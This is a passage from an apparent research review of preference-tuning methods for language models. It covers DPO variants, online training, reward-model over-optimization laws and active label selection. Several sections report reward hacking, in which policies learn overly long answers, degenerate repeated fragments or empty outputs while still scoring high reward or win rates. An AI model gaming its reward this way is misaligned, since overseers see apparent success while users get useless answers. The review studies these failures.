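For each variant, Li calculated a p-value, the probability of seeing a difference at least this large if the variant were really no different from DPO. Researchers usually call a result significant if p is below 0.05, which gives a false alarm in one of 20 tests of useless variants. With 19 independent tests, the chance of at least one false alarm would be

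1 − 0.95¹⁹ = 0.62

To prevent this, Li used the Bonferroni correction, which divides the threshold by the number of tests. With 19 tests, the threshold drops from 0.05 to 0.0026, which keeps the chance of any false alarm at 5% or less.

The best variant was ORPO, which adds a preference term to the SFT loss and needs no reference model. It averaged 53.9%, compared with 49.8% for DPO (p = 0.013). The difference would be significant if ORPO were the only variant tested, but not after correcting for all 19 variants in the study.

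The correction makes real differences easier to miss. Given how much the scores varied, ORPO would have needed a lead of about 6 points to pass the corrected test. Without the correction, the 95% interval for its lead runs from roughly 1 to 7 points, so the data are compatible with a gain that many teams would want. Li writes that the design had an 80% chance of detecting a 1-point difference, which can't be right if a measured lead of 4.1 points fails the test.

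The verdict also depends on how much DPO's scores vary. Their standard deviation was 2.3 points in this part of the study but only 0.6 in the rerun of the main comparison. With the smaller figure, ORPO would have passed easily. Also, 12 of the 20 variants ended with exactly the same training loss on every seed, apparently because of the same fault, so it's unclear why their scores varied at all.

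New runs comparing only ORPO and DPO would settle the question better than more analysis, since a single planned comparison needs no correction for multiple comparisons. ORPO might well do better on this task, because plain SFT also beat DPO at this size. That would be a reason to use some SFT on mathematics problems, but not necessarily to prefer ORPO elsewhere.

### When the test isn't the training task

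The 19.3-point spread on GSM8K almost disappeared on other tests. When Li tested five of the trained 1.5-billion-parameter models on 5,000 harder problems from the MATH benchmark, their scores ranged from 26.5% to 27.0%, a spread of 0.54 points. Across six methods, average scores on three general tests of science and common sense differed by at most 0.47 points.

Li takes this as evidence that the choice of method matters only on the task used for training. The MATH scores each have a standard error of about 0.6 points, so the order of the methods on that test is probably due to chance. On the general tests, training changed the average by no more than 0.3 points with any method. If training on school mathematics has no effect on common sense, every method will score about the same on common-sense tests. The result is reassuring about side effects, but it can't show whether the methods would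 differ after training on the broad data most developers use.

### Offline, semi-online and online training

*Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* tests the effect of fresh answers more cleanly, because it varies how fresh they are while keeping DPO as the loss. The researchers trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on answers from a copy of the policy, and replaced the copy with the current policy after every s updates. Training is fully online when s = 1, offline if they never replace the copy, and semi-online in between.

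They did this once with mathematics problems, where a program checked the answers, and once with 1,000 real user prompts, where a public reward model scored them. Two column headings in the paper's main chat table appear to be swapped, judging by the same models' scores in another of its tables. With that corrected, the results are:

| Training | MATH500 | AlpacaEval 2 (GPT-4 Turbo as judge) | AlpacaEval 2 (GPT-4o as judge) | Arena-Hard (GPT-4o as judge) |
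|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.4% | 27.3% | 32.0% | 27.8 |
| Offline DPO | 53.7% | 53.2% | 39.4% | 38.2 |
| Semi-online DPO, s = 10 | 57.2% | 81.6% | 61.1% | 43.0 |
| Online DPO | 58.7% | 83.1% | 62.8% | 50.4 |
| GRPO | 58.1% | 75.2% | 59.1% | 54.3 |

The first column is for policies trained on mathematics, and the others are for policies trained on chat. Offline DPO came last among the trained policies in every column. Its training answers came from the starting model, so the gap isn't due to using an unrelated model's answers. The choice of loss mattered less when the answers were generated during training. Online DPO and GRPO scored within a point of each other on MATH500, and each scored higher on some of the chat tests.

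In mathematics, training also didn't need to be fully online. The model scored 58.9%, as good as with any other method, when the copy that generates answers was replaced only every 100 updates. This is useful because a team can generate a large batch of answers in parallel instead of waiting after each update. For chat, training was unstable when the copy was replaced every 100 updates, and on Arena-Hard even replacing it every 10 updates did much worse than fully online training.

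Changes to the DPO loss made little difference here either. The researchers added an SFT term, then tried pairing every correct answer with every incorrect one, and finally combined that version with GRPO, but none of these changes clearly helped. Updating the reference model did matter. In some online runs, keeping it fixed made the answers collapse to a very short length, and updating it along with the policy helped prevent this.

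The chat gains are probably somewhat inflated, because the reward model scored long answers higher and the policies learned to write them. The team allowed for this by using a length-adjusted reward to choose between versions of the policies, and AlpacaEval 2 also adjusts for length. The study used only one starting model, and its error figures don't cover differences between training runs.

### Five qualities instead of one score

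Two methods with the same win rate may have different faults. Janiak, Moska and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Evaluation of Alignment Methods*, therefore compared PPO, DPO, ORPO and KTO on five separate qualities. They trained the original LLaMA 7B on general instructions and safety data, and had Llama 3.1 70B judge most of the qualities against reference answers. "Proactivity" means that when a model refuses a harmful request, it also explains the danger or offers a safer alternative. On prompts from outside the training data, the scores were as follows, with higher being better:

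| Method | Factuality | Conciseness | Diversity | Safety | Proactivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 0.61 | 0.49 | 0.54 | 0.60 | 0.10 |
| PPO | 0.59 | 0.56 | 0.54 | 0.86 | 0.46 |
| DPO | 0.66 | 0.26 | 0.52 | 0.92 | 0.63 |
| KTO | 0.67 | 0.32 | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.37 |
| ORPO | 0.62 | 0.44 | 0.56 | 0.71 | 0.23 |

DPO produced the safest and most proactive answers on these prompts, but also the wordiest. Janiak and colleagues think these traits are connected, because long answers leave room for advice when the model refuses and add padding when it doesn't. They recommend PPO for the best balance.

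That recommendation rests on the least reliable measurements. The judge agreed with human annotators on 98% of verdicts about whether a model had given a harmful answer, but on only 63% of those about conciseness. The paper's detailed tables also contain inconsistent conciseness scores for PPO at a lower randomness setting. One gives 0.58 and another implies 0.17, perhaps because the second describes a different PPO model.

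The safety results are more reliable but don't carry over to another model. On one set of harmful prompts, LLaMA gave harmful answers 2% of the time when trained with DPO and 34% when trained with KTO. When the team repeated the experiment with Qwen2, leaving out PPO, the rates were 42% for DPO and 16% for KTO. ORPO was the least safe of the preference methods on these prompts with both models. The large gap between SFT and everything else is weak evidence about the methods, because the SFT model was not trained on the safety data.

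### Tuning every method

Spangher, Pasumarthi and colleagues (2025), in *RLHF Algorithms Ranked*, dealt with the tuning problem directly. They gave each of 17 methods the same computing budget and tried three values for each of three settings, which took more than 3,500 runs in all. The policies were Gemma models with 2 billion parameters. A larger Gemma model then compared each method's best policy with the SFT model on 200 prompts per task:

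| Method | Win rate, Reddit summaries | Win rate, helpfulness and harmlessness |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 75% | 68% |
| DPO (online version) | 69% | 69% |
| REINFORCE with a baseline | 69% | 69% |
| IPO | 69% | 51% |
| PPO | 58% | 59% |
| KTO | 57% | 59% |

REINFORCE with a baseline is the basic update that PPO and GRPO build on, but it lacks PPO's limits on each step. It did as well as online DPO, and both beat PPO by about 10 points. Spangher and colleagues suspect that PPO's limits and the KL penalty together restrict the policy too much.

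The large differences are unlikely to be due to chance, since each win rate has a standard error of about 3.5 points. Small ones mean little, especially as the judge was right only about 70% of the time. A single benchmark would not have revealed IPO's 18-point drop from one task to the other. Even this much tuning may not have been enough, because most methods did best with the lowest learning rate tested and the ideal value could have been lower still. Some runs also earned high rewards while producing degenerate text, in one case a single word fragment repeated dozens of times.

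### The differences that recur

Fresh answers had an advantage in both mathematics and chat, which is consistent with the earlier experiments on summaries. In Li's study too, the best version of GRPO beat DPO by 8.9 points at 1.5 billion parameters, although the two methods also learned from different signals. At 0.5 billion, GRPO was slightly behind DPO and used about 46 times as much computation as the offline methods.

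Among methods that use fixed pairs, none consistently beats DPO. IPO scored 3 points higher than DPO on GSM8K at 1.5 billion parameters but 2.5 points lower at 7 billion. KTO and DPO switched order in the same way, and did so again in the safety tests when the model changed. Jin, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient-Aligned Pair Selection for Personalized Preference Optimization*, also found DPO more stable and effective than the variants they tried on a very different task, writing in the style of a particular user. DPO may not be the best loss for a given task, but a team has little reason to expect a gain from switching until it has tested the new loss on its own model.

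Studies also disagree on whether PPO or DPO works better. According to Spangher and colleagues' summary of the 2024 Tülu 2.5 experiments, PPO slightly outperformed DPO on several benchmarks, and better data and larger reward models also helped. Those experiments used offline DPO. Spangher and colleagues used online DPO in their own experiments, and it clearly beat PPO. Part of the apparent difference between PPO and DPO may therefore come from whether the training answers were newly generated, rather than from the loss function.

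The choice of prompts can matter far more than the choice of training method. In *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, online DPO raised the MATH500 score from 47.4% to 58.7% when trained on mathematics problems, but lowered it to 35.0% when trained on chat prompts. That is a difference of almost 24 points, compared with 0.6 points from replacing DPO with GRPO. Training on both kinds of prompts gave 57.3% on MATH500 and slightly better chat scores than training on chat alone.

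## How much feedback is needed

Two training methods can reach the same score and still need very different amounts of feedback to get there. To compare them, researchers draw a learning curve. They train on larger and larger parts of a dataset and plot the score against the number of judgements. The horizontal axis is usually logarithmic, so each step multiplies the number of judgements by the same factor. Suppose two methods give these win rates:

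| Comparisons | Method A | Method B |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 52% | 45% |
| 4,000 | 57% | 52% |
| 16,000 | 60% | 57% |
| 64,000 | 61% | 60% |

B needs four times as many comparisons as A to reach any given win rate, so on a logarithmic axis its curve is A's curve shifted to the right. To reach 55%, A needs about 2,300 comparisons and B about 9,200. Comparing the methods only at 64,000 would show a one-point lead, which could easily be due to chance, and would not reveal the fourfold difference in the data they need.

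A lead in points can't always be converted into a number of labels saved. Swamy and colleagues reported that online DPO led offline DPO by 10 to 12 points at every dataset size, but this lead corresponds to a definite number of labels only if offline DPO could eventually reach the same win rate. Results from the smallest datasets are also the least reliable, because they depend on which few labels the team happened to collect. One reason for caution is that 100 critiques seemed to bring GPT-3 to human level in 2022 but gave no gain in the larger study a year later.

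### Over-optimization

The amount of feedback also limits how far a team can safely optimize a policy against a reward model. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured this with simulated preferences, because enough human labels would have cost too much. They used InstructGPT's 6-billion-parameter reward model as the "gold" model, treating its scores as the true reward, and had it label 100,000 pairs of answers. They then trained proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on up to 90,000 of these pairs and optimized a policy against each proxy.

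The true reward rose at first, peaked and then fell, even as the proxy's score kept rising. If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, these formulas fitted the true gain well:

- best-of-N: d · (α − β · d)
- reinforcement learning: d · (α − β · log d)

Here α describes the initial rise and β describes how quickly the proxy's errors offset it. (This β is not the KL penalty.) For best-of-N, the KL divergence is log N − (N − 1)/N. If α is 1 and β is 0.25, the true gain peaks at a KL divergence of 4, or about the best of 150 answers, and falls back to zero at 16. If a better proxy lowers β to 0.2, the peak is 25% higher, at a divergence of 6.25, or about the best of 1,400.

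Random errors in the proxy can't by themselves explain the fall in true reward. If the errors are as large as the real differences between answers but unrelated to them, about half of any rise in the proxy's score is real, so true reward still rises. A fall requires a worse kind of error, as when a proxy trained on answers where longer was better keeps rewarding length after extra length stops helping.

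Training the proxy reward models on more comparisons raised the true reward and reduced over-optimization. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size did barely better than chance. Training on the same comparisons four times instead of once didn't change the true reward, while using four times as many comparisons helped substantially. A larger policy gained less from the same proxy, but its true reward peaked at nearly the same KL divergence.

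Overoptimization also occurs without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the reinforcement learning formula also fits the win rates of policies trained with DPO and similar methods. Correcting for answer length didn't prevent the decline in win rates.

### More prompts are not more feedback

Once a team has a reward model, it can train the policy on extra prompts without collecting new judgements. Hou, Du and colleagues (2024), in *Does RLHF Scale?*, did this with more than 200,000 prompts. The reward kept rising, but scores on mathematics and coding tests improved quickly at first and then almost levelled off. *Exploring Data Scaling Trends and Effects in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) reports a decline when the researchers raised the share of newly collected prompts from 10% to 20%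 or 50%. They suspect that good training prompts are scarce.

Adding data for the reward model worked much better. Hou and colleagues trained reward models on up to 11,000 mathematics questions, with as many as 40 solutions to each, and used the models for best-of-N. Accuracy rose almost linearly as they added questions. For the same amount of data, more questions helped more than more solutions per question. The labels recorded whether a solution was correct, so the result may not apply to matters of taste. They advise collecting as much varied data as possible for the reward model and using a moderate number of good prompts for the policy, which still seems sensible.

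### The square-root-log law

Gao and colleagues found no clean formula for the effect of dataset size. In September 2026, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, proposed one. If M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL budget, the largest divergence from the reference model that the team allows, then the attainable gain grows roughly as

√( min( log M, K ) )

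Their theory treats alignment as picking a good answer from a large collection. The answers' true rewards follow a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and each answer suits a given prompt with probability p. The reference model picks a suitable answer without knowing the rewards, so it earns μ on average. The trained policy picks after seeing the comparisons. Its gain, the average reward above μ, can't exceed

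σ · √( 2 · min( K, log(1 + 2pM) ) )

The limit from the KL budget follows in four steps:

1. Because the reference model ignores the rewards, the reward R of its answer is no more variable than the bell curve. For any positive number t, the average of e^(t(R − μ)) is at most e^(t²σ²/2).
2. A standard inequality limits how much an average can rise when the policy changes. For any quantity f, its average under the new policy is at most the KL divergence plus the logarithm of the average of e^f under the old one.
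3. Using t(R − μ) as f gives t · gain ≤ K + t²σ²/2.
4. Dividing by t gives gain ≤ K/t + tσ²/2. The right side is smallest when t = √(2K)/σ, which gives gain ≤ σ√(2K).

The limit from the data uses a different argument:

1. M comparisons involve at most 2M answers. The labels give no information about any other answer, so picking one of those gains nothing on average.
2. On average, at most 2pM of the compared answers suit the prompt. Even someone who knew their exact rewards could do no better than pick the best of them.
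3. Let Z be the amount by which the best one exceeds μ, or 0 if none does. Then e^(tZ) is at most 1 plus the sum of e^(t(R − μ)) over the suitable answers, so its average is at most (1 + 2pM) · e^(t²σ²/2).
4. The average of Z is at most the logarithm of that number divided by t, which is log(1 + 2pM)/t + tσ²/2. Choosing the best t again gives gain ≤ σ√(2 log(1 + 2pM)).

The growth is slow because the draws follow a bell curve. The best of 100 draws averages 2.5 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of 10,000 averages only 3.9. Even perfect knowledge of the compared answers wouldn't raise this ceiling, so noisy labels can't either.

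Aouad and colleagues also showed that a policy's gain can get within a factor of about √2 of the ceiling when M and K are large. They take about √(2M) answers, compare every pair once and rank the answers by their share of wins, so 4,950 comparisons are enough to rank 100 answers. With the same number of comparisons and error-free labels, a knockout tournament could find the best of 4,951 answers, but it requires choosing pairs as the results come in, and the theory assumes that the team chooses them all in advance.

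### How well the law fits

To test the effect of M, the researchers used a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the gold model and trained Qwen3 proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 600 to 300,000 of its comparisons. They applied best-of-N to 128 new prompts, with 8,192 answers to each, and recorded the highest true reward across all values of N. In a second version, they reweighted the same answers by their proxy scores, which approximates the ideal result of training with a KL penalty.

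For each setting, they fitted a straight line to ten training sizes, using four possible measures of the amount of data. The table gives R², the share of the variation in the gain that each line explains, for some of the settings:

| Proxy and test | √(log M) | log M | √M | M |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B, exact labels, best-of-N | 0.992 | 0.990 | 0.803 | 0.571 |
| 0.6B, noisy labels, best-of-N | 0.951 | 0.954 | 0.775 | 0.537 |
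| 1.7B, noisy labels, best-of-N | 0.963 | 0.957 | 0.743 | 0.511 |
| 4B, exact labels, reweighting | 0.970 | 0.963 | 0.721 | 0.476 |

The square-root-log law fit all ten settings closely, with an R² between 0.947 and 0.992, even though about a third of the labels in the noisy settings contradicted the gold model. The results also show little sign of Gao and colleagues' threshold of 2,000 comparisons. About three of the ten training sizes were at or below that threshold, and a flat stretch there would have made the fit noticeably worse. Newer pretrained models may need fewer labels before they start to improve.

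The evidence for the square root is much weaker than the evidence for the logarithm. Plain log M fits almost as well, and slightly better for the smallest proxy with noisy labels, although the square root of log M fits significantly better for the two larger proxies with exact labels. Between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, log M and its square root have a correlation of about 0.999, so they are hard to tell apart with this data. In either case, each further improvement requires multiplying the number of labels.

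The dataset grew by adding prompts, each with 300 comparisons, so the smallest dataset covered only two prompts and the largest covered 1,000. A team with 600 comparisons would normally spread them over hundreds of prompts. Given Hou and colleagues' results, the reward model would probably learn more this way, and the curve might then rise less steeply.

### What the law means for a small dataset

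Under the pure law, with a large enough KL budget, going from 1,000 to 100,000 comparisons multiplies the attainable gain by

√( log 100,000 / log 1,000 ) = √(5/3) = 1.29

so a hundred times as much data gives a gain about 29% larger. At the 61.5 seconds per comparison that Scheurer and colleagues measured, the extra labels would take almost 1,700 hours. Doubling the gain from 1,000 comparisons would take a trillion.

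These percentages are only a rough guide, because the fitted lines include a constant that the pure law leaves out, and the full bound depends on p, the share of compared answers that are relevant to a given prompt. If p is only 1%, the same increase in data raises the ceiling by 58%. More data therefore helps more when a model has to handle very varied requests.

The law also explains why the KL budget should be small when the dataset is small. The ceiling depends on the smaller of K and the logarithmic term. Letting the policy move further can raise the gain only while K is the smaller. Beyond that point, the comparisons contain too little information to guide the extra movement. With p at 1%, the two terms are equal at a KL divergence of 3.0 for 1,000 comparisons, roughly that of choosing the best of 56 answers, and at 7.6 for 100,000 comparisons, roughly that of choosing the best of 5,400.

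In the theory, raising the budget above that point neither raises nor lowers true reward, because the proxy is the best possible estimate from the comparisons. A trained reward model is a worse estimate, so true reward can fall, as it did in Gao and colleagues' experiments. A team with few labels can limit this with a stronger KL penalty, an earlier stop or a smaller N. Nobody knows p for real prompts, so the team can use the law to decide how the budget should grow with the data, but not where to set it. A fair learning curve needs a separately tuned budget at each dataset size, or the smallest datasets will look worse than they are.

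It's still unclear how well the law describes ordinary RLHF. Aouad and colleagues took all their preferences from a reward model, and they selected or reweighted answers from a fixed model without training a policy. They also used the gold scores to find the best stopping point, which a real team would have to estimate. They leave human preferences, policy training and adaptive collection of labels to future work.

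### A few comparisons per user

Learning one person's taste is the hardest case, because few people will answer more than a handful of questions and training a separate policy for each user takes far more. *Sample-efficient Personalization of Large Language Model Alignment with Multidimensional User Preference Data* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) uses a user's past choices to decide which pair to ask about next during online DPO. With the same number of questions, this method scored 0.6 to 1.5 points higher than ordinary online DPO on AlpacaEval 2. But the users were three language models, and the method needs a new label at every training step, so the result doesn't show what a few comparisons from a person can achieve.

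With so few labels, a system has to learn from many people how tastes vary, then work out where a new user fits. In November 2026, Fradkin, Si and Zervas tested this in *The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses* by simulating a service that gets answers from ten models and chooses which one to show. They estimated the range of tastes from about 115,000 votes on Arena (formerly Chatbot Arena). The average voter slightly preferred answers with tables, for example, but an estimated 42% of users preferred answers without them.

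A system given only users' average tastes beat the best single model 54% of the time, and one given each user's exact tastes beat it 65% of the time. To learn a new user's tastes, the service showed two answers to each prompt and updated its estimate after every choice. After 40 choices, it had closed 58% of the gap in average user satisfaction between the two systems.

The service had an advantage because it started with information about how tastes vary across users. The simulated users also had fixed tastes and chose exactly as the fitted model assumes. Fradkin and colleagues acknowledge that some of the variation they attribute to differences between people may come from the same person wanting different things at different times, which would be much harder to learn. The gains also depend on having ten finished answers to choose from. When the service used 40 choices to pick one model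 for each user in advance, it beat the best single model only 53% of the time.

Results from real users are more modest. *PerSPL* (Xu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) trained personalized reward models and tested how often they predicted a new user's choices. On Chatbot Arena data, with 12 labelled pairs per new user, these models were right 81.0% of the time, compared with 78.1% for a single reward model fitted to everyone. The test included only 19 new users, and the results varied by 2 to 3 points between runs. On Reddit summaries, with 50 pairs per new user, accuracy was about 70%, compared with 64% to 65% for the shared model.

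In a test with simulated users, more labels from the same person added little. Accuracy rose from 65.5% with 10 pairs per new user to 66.0% with 50. This is probably partly because the reward model learns a small set of scoring rules from earlier users, two to five in the main experiments, and fits only the weights on those rules for each new user. With two rules, there is one number to estimate, and a few comparisons can be enough for that. More comparisons can't make the model fit preferences that the rules don't cover.

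## Whether choosing what to label saves labels

If ten times as many comparisons improve a model only slightly, a team may gain more by choosing its comparisons carefully. In active selection, a program scores each candidate comparison by how informative its label would be, raters label only the highest-scoring ones, and their labels change the scores for the next round. Researchers have tried many scoring rules. *Who Should We Listen to More?* (2026) lists rules based on the variety of a policy's answers, the gradients of its implied scores, or how much a label would narrow down the reward model's parameters.

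When a reward model gives each of two answers a 50% chance of winning, it is hard to tell whether the answers are equally good or the model's training data had nothing like them. A label teaches almost nothing in the first case, because it is random, but may teach a lot in the second. One solution is to train many reward models on the same data and compare their predictions. If they all predict 50%, the variance of the predictions is 0. If half predict 10% and half predict 90%, the average is still 50%, but the variance is 0.16, and a label would be evidence for one half of the models over the other.

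### The Google DeepMind experiment

Earlier work on active selection had reported savings of two to five times. In March 2026, Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, reported more than tenfold. They trained a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model that had already gone through SFT, using 200,000 prompts on writing, coding, mathematics and other subjects. For each batch of 64 prompts:

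1. The policy writes 16 answers to every prompt.
2. An ensemble of 100 small networks, attached to the reward model's main network, predicts the winner of each of the 120 possible pairs.
3. The rater compares the two answers on which the predictions vary most.
4. The choices update the reward model and the ensemble, and the reward model's scores then update the policy.

Each member of the ensemble contains a small random network that training never changes. The members' predictions come to agree where the labels are enough to determine the answer, and the random networks keep the predictions different elsewhere. For a prompt asking whether a comment is positive or negative, the rule avoids comparing "Positive." with "Positive sentiment." and favors comparing "positive" with "Neutral."

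Online runs like this one tend to improve for a while and then collapse. The team prevented this with a small change to the policy update, which is

(p − ½ + ε) · ∇ log π(y|x)

minus a penalty for moving away from an average of the policy's recent parameters. Here p is the reward model's probability that answer y beats the other answer in its pair, and ε is a small positive number that the team calls an affirmative nudge. Each pair enters the update twice, once in each order. If p is 0.8 for the better answer, then without the nudge the two answers get weights of +0.3 and −0.3. If ε is 0.05, they get +0.35 and −0.25. The nudge therefore adds a slight push towards whatever the policy has just written. That probably counteracts the problem seen in DPO, where both answers in a pair can become less likely. A lower learning rate, or a return to an earlier version of the policy, also avoided the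 collapse but gave worse results.

With fewer than 20,000 choices, this method matched offline RLHF trained on 200,000.

### How much of the gain comes from selection

Selection accounts for only part of the saving. The DeepMind team compared four methods:

- offline RLHF, where every pair comes from the SFT model;
- periodic RLHF, which draws pairs from a newly trained policy after every 25,600 choices;
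- online RLHF, which updates the policy after every 64 choices and picks two of the 16 answers at random;
- online RLHF with selection.

Only the difference between the third and fourth methods measures the benefit of selection. Asghari and colleagues found large gains from both online training and selection, but the tenfold figure is relative to offline RLHF, so it includes both gains. A team that already collects comparisons of its current policy's answers can expect to save less by adding selection.

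A reward model based on Gemini 1.5 Pro, which Google had trained on real human feedback, made all the choices in place of human raters and also graded the final policies. The experiment therefore measures how quickly a policy learns one fixed set of preferences. A policy that had learned to exploit the reward model's mistakes would still get a high grade. The simulated choices also follow the Bradley-Terry model exactly, which human choices don't. The team developed its algorithms by trial and error using free simulated labels, but a team with human raters would have to pay for some of that experimentation.

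The paper's most dramatic number, a 1,000-fold saving with a million labels, is an extrapolation. It comes from fitting this curve to the win rates of the offline and the most efficient methods:

win rate = 1 − 0.5 · (n/a)^(−b)

where n is the number of labels, and a and b are fitted separately for each method. A 1,000-fold saving means that offline RLHF would need a billion labels, which is 5,000 times more than the experiment used. For a tenfold saving at 20,000 labels to become a thousandfold saving at a million, b has to be about 2.2 times as large for the new method as for offline RLHF, and to stay that way far beyond the data. Nobody has tested this.

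### Why the square-root-log law leaves room for such savings

Under the square-root-log law, gains grow very slowly with the number of comparisons, so a method that improves the gain only slightly can match a tenfold increase in labels. Going from 20,000 to 200,000 comparisons raises the gain by only 11%. A method that gets an 11% larger gain from 20,000 comparisons therefore saves 180,000 labels.

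Aouad and colleagues also assume that the team chooses all its pairs in advance. The DeepMind method instead uses earlier results to choose each batch. A knockout tournament also uses earlier results to choose its next pairs, which is why it needs so few comparisons.

Online training also changes which answers are available, whereas the theory assumes a fixed collection. The DeepMind policy generated new answers after each update, so later comparisons involved better answers than the SFT model would usually give.

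Using earlier labels to choose the next pairs requires raters who can respond quickly. At 64 labels per update, collecting 20,000 labels takes more than 300 rounds, which is impractical with a vendor that delivers over a six-week period. *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?* (2026) covers the case where a team has generated all its answers from the SFT model and must choose the pairs before seeing any feedback. It derives guarantees for the final policy when labels are limited, but the team can't use earlier results to choose later pairs.

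### The case for asking about near-ties

Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, argue that many selection rules ask about the wrong pairs because they consider only how uncertain an estimate is. Suppose a reward model estimates the score difference in one pair as 3 ± 2 and in another as 0.2 ± 0.8. A rule that looks for the widest range asks about the first pair. But that range runs from 1 to 5, so the reward model already knows which answer is better. The second range runs from −0.6 to 1.0 and leaves the winner in doubt. Their rule asks about the pair with the largest value of

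margin of error − |estimated difference|

which is −1 for the first pair and 0.6 for the second.

They prove that this can save many labels in a simple case. There are d pairs, each of which depends on its own feature, so a label for one gives no information about the others. The score difference is 1 in every pair except one, where it is a small number ε. Leaving out constants and logarithms, a rule based on uncertainty alone needs d/ε² labels to identify all the winners, while theirs needs d + 1/ε². If d is 100 and ε is 0.1, these formulas give 10,000 and 200 labels.

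The proof assumes that scores are a weighted sum of known features. A more serious limitation is that it treats every pair as equally important. In the example, about half of the 200 labels go to the one near-tie, where choosing the worse answer would lower the score by only 0.1 points. That loss may not matter to a team that wants a good policy. Zhao and Jun report that their rules improved both reward-model accuracy and best-of-N selection on real preference data, but they leave open how much a more accurate reward model improves a trained policy.

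### The case for large gaps

DPO may need a quite different kind of pair. In *ActiveUltraFeedback*, Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026) tested nine methods of choosing pairs. Two were new and based on delta learning, the idea that a clear difference in quality between two answers matters more than the quality of either one. For each prompt, 30 open-weight models wrote an answer, and an ensemble like DeepMind's predicted the answers' scores. One of the nine methods then picked two answers, and an LLM judge graded them.

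A small example shows how the rules differ. Suppose the ensemble estimates the scores of three answers as 3 ± 0.3 for A, 2 ± 1 for B and 0 ± 0.3 for C. Taking the extremes of those ranges gives the following chances under the Bradley-Terry model:

| Pair | Lowest plausible chance that the first wins | Highest plausible chance | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 43% | 91% | 48 points |
| B and C | 67% | 96% | 30 points |
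| A and C | 92% | 97% | 6 points |

InfoMax, a rule that selects for uncertainty, picks A and B. DeltaUCB, one of the new rules, picks A and C because A's lead over C could be the largest. DRTS, the other new rule, adds randomness. It draws a plausible score for every answer and picks the answer with the highest, then redraws the scores and picks the answer with the lowest.

The researchers used the resulting pairs to train a policy with DPO and, separately, a reward model. Both started from the 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3 SFT model. The table gives the gains over that model in percentage points:

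| How the pair was chosen | Answers judged per prompt | Policy, average of four benchmarks | Reward model, RewardBench 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 2 | 4.6 | 27.8 |
| InfoMax | 2 | 1.6 | 29.7 |
| DRTS | 2 | 12.7 | 31.2 |
| DeltaUCB | 2 | 12.0 | 33.9 |
| Best and worst of all 30 | 30 | 11.1 | 31.8 |
| Large Qwen model over small one | 0 | 13.7 | 10.0 |

Policies trained on 5,000 to 10,000 pairs chosen by the two new rules were better than those trained on 60,000 random pairs. Reward models benefited less, since they needed about 40,000 selected pairs to match the full set.

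AlpacaEval 2 contributed much of the policies' gain. On the other three benchmarks, which cover mathematics, following instructions and truthfulness, DRTS still gained more than random choice, averaging 8.3 points against 3.6. However, the best method for DPO used no labels. It paired answers from a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model and a 0.6-billion-parameter one, and treated the larger model's answer as the preferred one. But reward models trained on those pairs performed poorly, and the method lost its lead when IPO or SimPO replaced DPO.

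The savings also apply only to labels. To compare the rules, Melikidze and colleagues ran 30 models on every prompt and had the judge score all the answers beforehand. They acknowledge that generating so many answers is expensive.

InfoMax's results help to reconcile this study with DeepMind's. In InfoMax, uncertain pairs were about as good as random ones for training a reward model but much worse for DPO. DPO trains the policy directly on the pairs that raters label, and two nearly equal answers give a weak and noisy training signal. DeepMind's method can ask raters about uncertain pairs because it doesn't train the policy on those pairs alone. It also uses the answers that the reward model scores highest and lowest out of the 16, which gives the policy pairs with large gaps in score that no rater has to label.

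### When random choice does as well

Oh, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Random Is Hard to Beat*, found no consistent benefit from selection in online DPO. They trained four policies with 1.7 to 7 billion parameters for harmlessness, helpfulness or following instructions. Their rule, adapted from earlier work, first picks the prompts on which the policy's answers are least predictable. It then picks the pairs with the largest gap between the policy's own implied scores. Random choice had the same labelling budget. These are some of the win rates against the SFT model, averaged over three runs:

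| Task and judge | Policy | Random | Selected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions, GPT-5 | Qwen2.5 7B | 54.7% | 49.0% |
| Harmlessness, GPT-5 mini | Qwen3 1.7B | 85.1% | 66.4% |
| Harmlessness, Skywork reward model | Qwen3 1.7B | 60.9% | 61.5% |
| Harmlessness, Beaver reward model | Gemma 2B | 54.9% | 75.9% |

Choosing what to label did clearly worse in the first two comparisons and equally well in the third. It seems to have done much better in the last, but results there varied by about 20 points between runs.

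Selection also lengthened each cycle of labelling and training from 9 seconds to 181. That is a strong objection when a model supplies the labels, as it did here, but a weaker one with human raters. If a cycle covers 64 comparisons, the training batch size, and each takes the 61.5 seconds that Scheurer and colleagues measured, the raters need 66 minutes. Three extra minutes of computing would be well worth it if selection saved even a tenth of the labels, but this rule didn't save any.

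Some policies also lost general ability while their win rates rose. The worst cases came from harmlessness training with DeBERTa, a small and fairly weak reward model. Oh and colleagues report win rates often above 90% there, alongside drops of more than 10 points in average accuracy on seven standard benchmarks. The clearest example is Qwen3 1.7B with random pairs, which won 97.9% of comparisons and lost 5.3 points of accuracy, averaged over three runs. Llama and Gemma lost more on average, 11.5 and 12.4 points, but their runs varied so much that a collapse in one of the three probably explains most of each loss.

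The collapsed policies gave useless answers. When asked what naphthalene does, a Llama model replied that an election hadn't been rigged. In a Gemma run with the Beaver reward model, the average answer shrank from 206 characters to zero, and all 16 sampled answers were empty from step 500 onwards. The win rate was still above 0.7.

Selection prevented this in some cases, but not reliably. For Gemma with DeBERTa, it cut the average loss from 12.4 points to 0.4. But when the researchers trained Llama to follow instructions with the same judge, selection led to an average loss of 9.4 points, while random choice led to a gain of 1.1.

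### Why the studies disagree

The three experiments differ in almost every respect that could matter:

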